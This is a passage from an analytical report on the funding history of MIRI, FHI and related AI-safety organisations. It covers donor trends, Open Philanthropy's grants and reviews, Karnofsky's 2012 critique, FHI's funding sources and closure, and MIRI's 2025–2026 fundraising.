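Changes to US tax deduction rules also can't by themselves explain why 2019 was worse than 2018, because they took effect in 2018, unless donors responded by combining two years' gifts and giving them in 2018.

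MIRI had also stopped publishing most of its research. According to Timelines, it announced this policy on November 22, 2018, four days before that year's fundraiser began, so 2019 was the first year in which donors had much time to consider it. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could no longer judge its work well enough to give. Their comments are better evidence of the policy's effect than the drop from 348 donors to 259, because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person and had many more of them in 2019.

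## How far did MIRI, FHI and other groups depend on individual donors?

MIRI's fundraisers account for only part of its income. In full-year totals, individuals supplied most of its donations until 2018. Institutional funders gave more in 2019 and 2020, but two gifts of cryptocurrency put individuals far ahead again in 2021. FHI depended much less on individual donors, at least directly.

### Individual giving as a share of MIRI's donations

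ProPublica publishes MIRI's total contributions for each year from 2010 to 2024, but these totals combine gifts from individuals with grants from institutions. Subtracting the institutional grants with known dates gives an upper limit on what individuals gave.

| Year | All contributions | Dated institutional grants | Individuals, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.58M | none | $1.58M (100%) |
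| 2016 | $2.28M | $0.50M | $1.78M (78%) |
| 2017 | $5.85M | $1.35M | $4.50M (77%) |
| 2018 | $5.52M | $1.40M | $4.12M (75%) |
| 2019 | $4.55M | $2.91M | $1.64M (36%) |
| 2020 | $7.63M | $6.21M | $1.42M (19%) |
| 2021 | $25.77M | $3.85M | $21.92M (85%) |

These grants came from Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. The last two rows assume that Open Philanthropy paid half of a two-year grant in each year. If SFF's $903,000 counts as a gift from Tallinn and McCaleb, individuals' share for 2020 rises to 30 percent. The 2019 share could be as low as 24 percent, because Open Philanthropy added $540,000 to its grant late that year.

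MIRI also lists some grants without dates, including $412,252 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Tallinn co-founded. If all of that arrived in 2015, when FLI made its first grants, individuals gave 74 percent of that year's contributions. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $689,000 on top of its 2020 grant. If all of that came in 2018, individuals' share for that year falls to 62 percent.

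From 2022 to 2024 MIRI received $3.4 million in contributions and spent $18.7 million. It paid for most of the difference from savings. In 2024 it took in $595,907 from donors and $894,015 from investments and sales of assets, according to MIRI's *Form 990* (2025). MIRI still depended on individuals in these years, since it was largely spending what Buterin and the anonymous MKR donor had given in 2021.

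### Why did institutional money come late?

Karnofsky and his colleagues at GiveWell considered SIAI years before Open Philanthropy funded it. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous but did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors.

In 2011, SIAI's staff told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans for more funding, which he took to mean they weren't yet asking for GiveWell's recommendation. He accepted many of their more controversial premises but doubted they had the right team. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial inventions. The staff replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals, but that inventions useful for building general AI might be dangerous.

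Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell still didn't plan to recommend SIAI. He made three main objections to its arguments:

- SIAI hoped to design an AI whose goals were safe for humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory first.
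- SIAI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought it could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the decision to the user.
- He thought it over 90 percent likely that SIAI's distinction between safe and unsafe goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant, because so little was known about how AI would develop.

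Karnofsky also criticised SIAI for having few impressive endorsements, spending much of its time on work that seemed unrelated to its goals, and losing the equivalent of 22 percent of its 2009 budget to theft. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. He thought withholding money from SIAI would do more for its mission than donating, partly because it would push SIAI to improve.

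Muehlhauser, replying for SIAI, agreed with many of the complaints about its past management. He thought others were wrong but admitted that SIAI had not answered them clearly in writing. On tools and agents, he argued that a tool could have dangerous hidden flaws and that people would have strong incentives to turn it into an agent, so the world would need safety experts either way. He said SIAI had done little research because it lacked the money and public interest to form a research team, which would cost at least a few million dollars a year.

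Karnofsky wanted to see results before recommending SIAI, but SIAI needed money to produce them. Individual donors could give without waiting for the results or his recommendation. SIAI's contributions rose by 51 percent in 2012, the year Karnofsky advised people to withhold their money. Donors might have given more without his criticism, but enough kept giving for the institute to grow and then to make research its main work in 2013.

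MIRI had also made little effort to win grants. In an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Muehlhauser described grant writing as something MIRI was trying out "to see if that works".

In a 2016 summary for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky said he had changed his mind about the importance of risks from AI and about how much weight to give measurable results. He had originally guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, but he revised that view as he got to know the field better. Both changes weakened his earlier case against funding an organisation like MIRI.

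### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics helped review them, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

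Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's theoretical research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It likened the reviewed results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress.

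Because of the review, Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 despite "strong reservations". It thought its assessment could be wrong, and that MIRI had been early to explain the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. It also expected MIRI to get less money from traditional sources than most other research groups it could support.

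In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had very positively reviewed "logical induction", MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, but now saw a stronger case that it might be extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

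Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its first payment of $1.25 million equaled 59 percent of MIRI's spending in 2017, but the $1.4 million it paid in 2018 equaled only 38 percent, because MIRI had expanded after the large individual gifts of 2017.

Sources give different amounts for the next grant because Open Philanthropy increased it. MIRI (2019) announced $2,112,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the total as $2,652,500, including money added in November 2019. A committee of staff and outside advisors had set the original amount by averaging its members' votes.

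MIRI (2020) then announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy. This grant and the second half of the 2019 grant came to about $8.76 million, or 60 percent of what MIRI spent in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and again relied on its committee to set the amount. The larger grant is therefore only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had become more convinced by MIRI's research.

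Even this grant was meant to include $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with the partnership, and other funders replaced the money. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the remaining $6,243,750 in its grant record *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*.

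### How FHI's funding differed

From 2005 to 2016, FHI got about 60 percent of its money from the Oxford Martin School, 20 percent from the insurer Amlin and 20 percent from private donors, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg was a researcher at FHI and describes the history as his own perspective. The table lists the amounts he gives, including later grants.

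| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3M |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2M |
| One private donor, in support of that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, for joint research on risk in the insurance industry | 2013–2016 | £0.9M |
| Donations from private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
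| FLI, to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8M |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6M |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3M |

Sandberg does not make clear whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000. The percentages also seem to leave out research grants, such as the European Union's funding for a project on human enhancement from 2006 to 2008. FHI later won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council. Private donors' true share before 2016 was therefore probably below 20 percent.

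These figures don't suggest that technology and cryptocurrency donors sustained FHI in its first decade. At $1.60 to the pound, £760,000 is about $1.2 million, less than a fifth of the contributions MIRI received between 2010 and 2015 alone. Sandberg's breakdown doesn't name the private donors, so it doesn't show whether Tallinn was one of them or how much he gave.

But one wealthy person was essential to FHI. James Martin, an author and consultant on computing, provided its initial funding through the Oxford Martin School, then called the James Martin 21st Century School. He also promoted FHI's work during visits to Oxford. If all the school's money counts as Martin's, individuals supplied about 80 percent of the funding in Sandberg's breakdown. Unlike donations to MIRI, Martin's money passed through a university school, which also expected research to be relevant to policy.

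FHI wanted more money from individuals. Sandberg quotes a comment that the lack of private funding forced FHI to seek academic grants and do less relevant work. The commenter worried that potential donors would see this work as a reason not to give.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant made money much less of a constraint for FHI. The donation was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but a large part remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from fundraising or hiring. Getting one small grant into FHI's account had taken 308 emails, even after the funder and the university had approved it. FHI closed on April 16, 2024, and Sandberg attributes the closure mainly to its relationship with the faculty, not a lack of donors.

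### Other early groups

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, began among people connected to SIAI. Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment notes that MIRI gave substantial initial support to CFAR and to SPARC, a summer programme for students with mathematical talent. Because MIRI then relied mainly on individual gifts, its donors indirectly helped to start both groups. Some also gave directly. For example, a public donations database lists $90,000 from Blake Borgeson to CFAR.

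Besides funding organisations, Tallinn co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened at the University of Cambridge in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the Cambridge centre's first executive director.

### What donors gave besides money

Well-known donors also lent SIAI credibility. In the 2011 interview, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn as probably its two most impressive supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days asking people around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and had found none. Tallinn then discussed the institute with Karnofsky and, in that conversation, published by GiveWell (2011), suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly.

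These endorsements didn't persuade Karnofsky. A year later he still thought SIAI had too few, and he suspected that Thiel disagreed with its specific views.

Some donors examined the organisation closely or helped to run it. Reinhart began giving only after he studied SIAI's tax returns in 2011, and MIRI now lists his donations at $50,050. Evans and Borgeson served on MIRI's board without pay, according to its tax returns.

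MIRI's list also includes many people who have worked in AI safety research. Buck Shlegeris, who later led the research group Redwood Research, gave $72,684. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave $33,104, and Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave $10,055. Marcello Herreshoff, an early SIAI researcher, gave $49,110. Three other donors on the list, Scott Worley, Jeremy Schlatter and Nicolas Tarleton, appear in MIRI's tax returns as paid employees. Together they gave about $98,500.

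The undated totals, including Soares's, fit equally well with people donating before they became researchers and with researchers donating from their salaries. There is some evidence of the second pattern. MIRI thanked János Kramár of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq for gifts of roughly $5,000 or more in its 2025 fundraiser, when both already worked in the field. Either may also have given earlier, and Kramár's lifetime total is $47,424.

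### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026

MIRI held no fundraiser for six years after 2019. By its next one, it had moved from mainly technical research to warning the public and policymakers about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans. MIRI (2025) said it did not know how many past donors would support this new work.

MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves and to spend about $8 million the next year. It needed another $6 million to reach its target of two years' reserves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million that donors gave, so donors had to give the other $4.4 million.

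According to MIRI, about 350 donors gave $1,802,437, and matching funds brought the fundraiser's total to $3.4 million. The 155 returning donors gave 62 percent of the donated money, averaging about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. MIRI received 71 percent of the money on or after December 25, including $582,427 on the last day of the year.

MIRI described its 2025 fundraiser as its largest ever, but that is true only if the match counts. Donors themselves gave about $400,000 less than in the 2017 fundraiser, which raised $2.2 million excluding the poker players' match. MIRI suggested that a weak cryptocurrency market may have reduced giving in 2025.

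In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. Moskovitz then gave $10 million. The anonymous donor was probably an Ethereum investor, because MIRI now lists one who gave in 2026, ranked between Buterin ($5.4 million) and Tallinn ($1.6 million). Moskovitz does not appear under his own name on either of MIRI's lists of major donors, although $10 million would put him above every other named individual.

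The fundraiser and the two later gifts brought in $16.3 million. Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave 79 percent of it, roughly 350 other donors gave 11 percent, and SFF gave 10 percent. At $8 million a year, the two later gifts would pay for about nineteen months of MIRI's work, and the donations from the fundraiser would cover less than three months.
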